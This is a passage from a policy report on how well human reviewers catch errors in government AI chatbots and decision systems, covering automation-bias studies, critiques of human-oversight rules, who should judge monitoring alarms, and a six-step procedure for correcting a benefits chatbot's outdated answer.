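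In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct outputs. If reviewers did equally well on the chatbot's first queue and had time to read all of it, they would find 20 of the 45 distortions but also reject about 100 sound answers. If they replaced those sound answers with wrong ones, the review would introduce five times as many errors as it removed. Checking a benefits answer against a regulation is probably easier than judging a teaching video, so the example shows only that a moderate error rate can make a review do more harm than good when most of the alarms are false.

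People also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) confirmed this in labelling experiments. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced mistakes, but it didn't reduce misses in one study where 10% of items were targets and individuals missed more than half of them. If three people each independently miss 60% of targets, a majority vote misses about 65%. Real distortions make up only 4% of the chatbot's first queue, so adding reviewers and taking a vote might not help.

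Seeing the machine's answer can also make people less accurate. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles on the rules for food benefits. Without help, the caseworkers got 49% of the questions right. Those who saw suggestions from a chatbot that was 96–100% accurate scored 27 percentage points higher. On the 35 questions for which the researchers had also prepared wrong suggestions, a wrong one lowered accuracy by 18 points from a base of 38%. The drop was greatest on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of unaided caseworkers answered correctly, where a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds.

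The caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was almost zero (0.04). They also rejected good advice. On hard questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot got only 65% right, when they could have scored 100% by following it.

Experience provides some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

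The European Commission's research centre tested whether overseers would resist a biased system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that using a "fair" AI reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it. Relying on the overseers therefore did not reduce bias the way improving the system did.

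### Helping reviewers do better

There is no dependable fix. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) found that training and confidence scores had inconsistent benefits. Gosciak and colleagues suggest showing staff the exact words of the policy so that they can check an answer themselves, but were still studying whether this improves accuracy. They also warn that busy staff may not have time to follow a citation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that reviewers need to notice the cues that something is wrong, which a badly designed screen or too little time can prevent.

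An operator could also have the reviewer look up the earnings limit before seeing the chatbot's answer. None of these experiments tested this, but it would keep a wrong answer from influencing the lookup, and the caseworkers did best on easy questions when they saw no wrong advice. Another option is to mix known distortions into the queue, so that reviewers encounter distortions more often and the operator can measure what share they catch.

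The evidence casts doubt on human review as a government's main safeguard. Green examined 41 policy documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven demanded "meaningful" human input. Green argues that an agency can get round the restrictions on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody rubber-stamp each one, and that none of the seven policies demanding "meaningful" input defines the term.

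Green mainly objects that people are bad at deciding when to overrule a machine. Police in London believed that matches from a facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled a risk score in order to detain people whom it recommended for release. Green concludes that policies requiring human oversight create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm algorithms cause. Green also cites contrary evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

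Green wrote before government chatbots became common, but the newer experiments mostly support the argument. Those experiments don't justify removing reviewers, because a distortion can't be corrected if nobody checks for it. But before a public body relies on its reviewers, it should measure how many errors they catch.

### Deciding whether an anomaly is a fault

A reviewer also needs to know the right answer, and people may disagree about that. Axelsson pointed out that nobody can judge an anomaly detector without a well-founded idea of normal behaviour.

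A change in the law is the easiest case. Before the carers' limit rises from £180 to £200 in April, the department can enter the new limit and its start date in the monitoring software. From that date, the software should accept £200 and raise an alarm for any answer that still gives £180.

Acting on an alarm is harder when an official narrows what a chatbot may discuss. After America.gov began refusing questions about the 2020 election, its operator could have updated the baseline to treat refusals as normal, and the alarms would have stopped. Critics could still have argued that the chatbot was withholding facts it should provide. That dispute is about what the government should tell the public, so more data can't settle it.

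If the system was wrong from the start, as Robodebt was, the baseline contains the fault. The reviewer then has to check the system against the law instead, and may have to tell a senior official that the approved rule is unlawful.

Different people should therefore make these decisions. Technical staff can decide whether the software has broken down. The official responsible for carers' grants, with a lawyer's help if necessary, should decide whether an answer states the rules correctly. If the alarm concerns an instruction that managers approved, someone outside their control, such as an ombudsman, an audit office or a court, should decide. The managers can explain their reasons but shouldn't be able to close the case.

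*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. For an alarm, the record should also include the answer, the version of the baseline, the rule the reviewer applied and the reason for the decision. The reason should be specific enough for an outsider to check against the regulation and challenge, such as "Closed because the regulation sets the limit at £200 from April and the answer said £200" rather than "False alarm, closed". The operator should record dismissed alarms as carefully as confirmed ones, since a manager who wanted to hide a distortion would probably dismiss the alarm.

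### From an alarm to a correction

An operator should decide in advance what will happen after an alarm. Suppose that in early June, 60 days after the limit rose, a reviewer confirms that the carers' chatbot is still giving £180. The operator could respond in six steps:

1. Preserve the evidence. Staff save the question, the answer, the retrieved passages and the current versions of the prompt, filters and page. They do this first because a repair could overwrite them.
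2. Limit or withdraw the answer. The chatbot shows a fixed sentence with the correct limit and a phone number, and continues to answer other questions. The duty officer needs authority to do this at a weekend.
3. Find the cause. Staff compare the approved page, the live page and the chatbot's copy, and discover that the copy missed April's update. They then check whether other pages missed it too.
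4. Trace the people affected. At two questions a day, about 120 answers used the old page. The operator contacts anyone it can identify and puts a notice in the app for the rest. It also tells carers' charities, whose advisers may have repeated the wrong figure.
5. Correct the record. Staff update the copy, delete any stored answers and ask the question repeatedly to confirm the repair. If a carer gave up her grant because of the wrong answer, the department reconsiders her case. If a wrong figure has entered somebody's file, staff mark the correction but keep the original entry, so that a tribunal can see what earlier decisions relied on.
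6. Publish what happened. The notice gives the false statement, the dates, the number of answers, the cause and the remedy, so that people who never complained can recognise their own case.

After an alarm about a fraud score, a public body could limit the damage by suspending any investigation that relied on the score until somebody has reviewed it. A drafting tool would need a slightly different response, because staff may have copied its mistake into letters or other files.

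Public bodies have taken several of these steps after serious failures. Michigan reviewed its fraud findings and refunded money, Australia cancelled the debts it had raised through averaging, and the Dutch probation service stopped using its faulty algorithm. But these corrections took years and followed legal challenges, political pressure or inspections, so they provide little evidence on whether acting quickly on automatic alarms reduces harm.

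The food benefit reviews are closer to a test. Chohlas-Wood cites one state's projection, based on past data, that having experienced staff check selected cases would reduce its payment errors by about 25%. Chohlas-Wood recommends comparing AI flags with human assessments first, then running pilots that measure how quickly and accurately staff resolve them. The pilots should also measure whether the checks delay payments or lead to more demands for documents, because waiting an extra month for a correct payment also harms a family. The most useful results from a similar pilot for the carers' chatbot would be how many of the people who received those 120 wrong answers later got the right limit, and how long it took.
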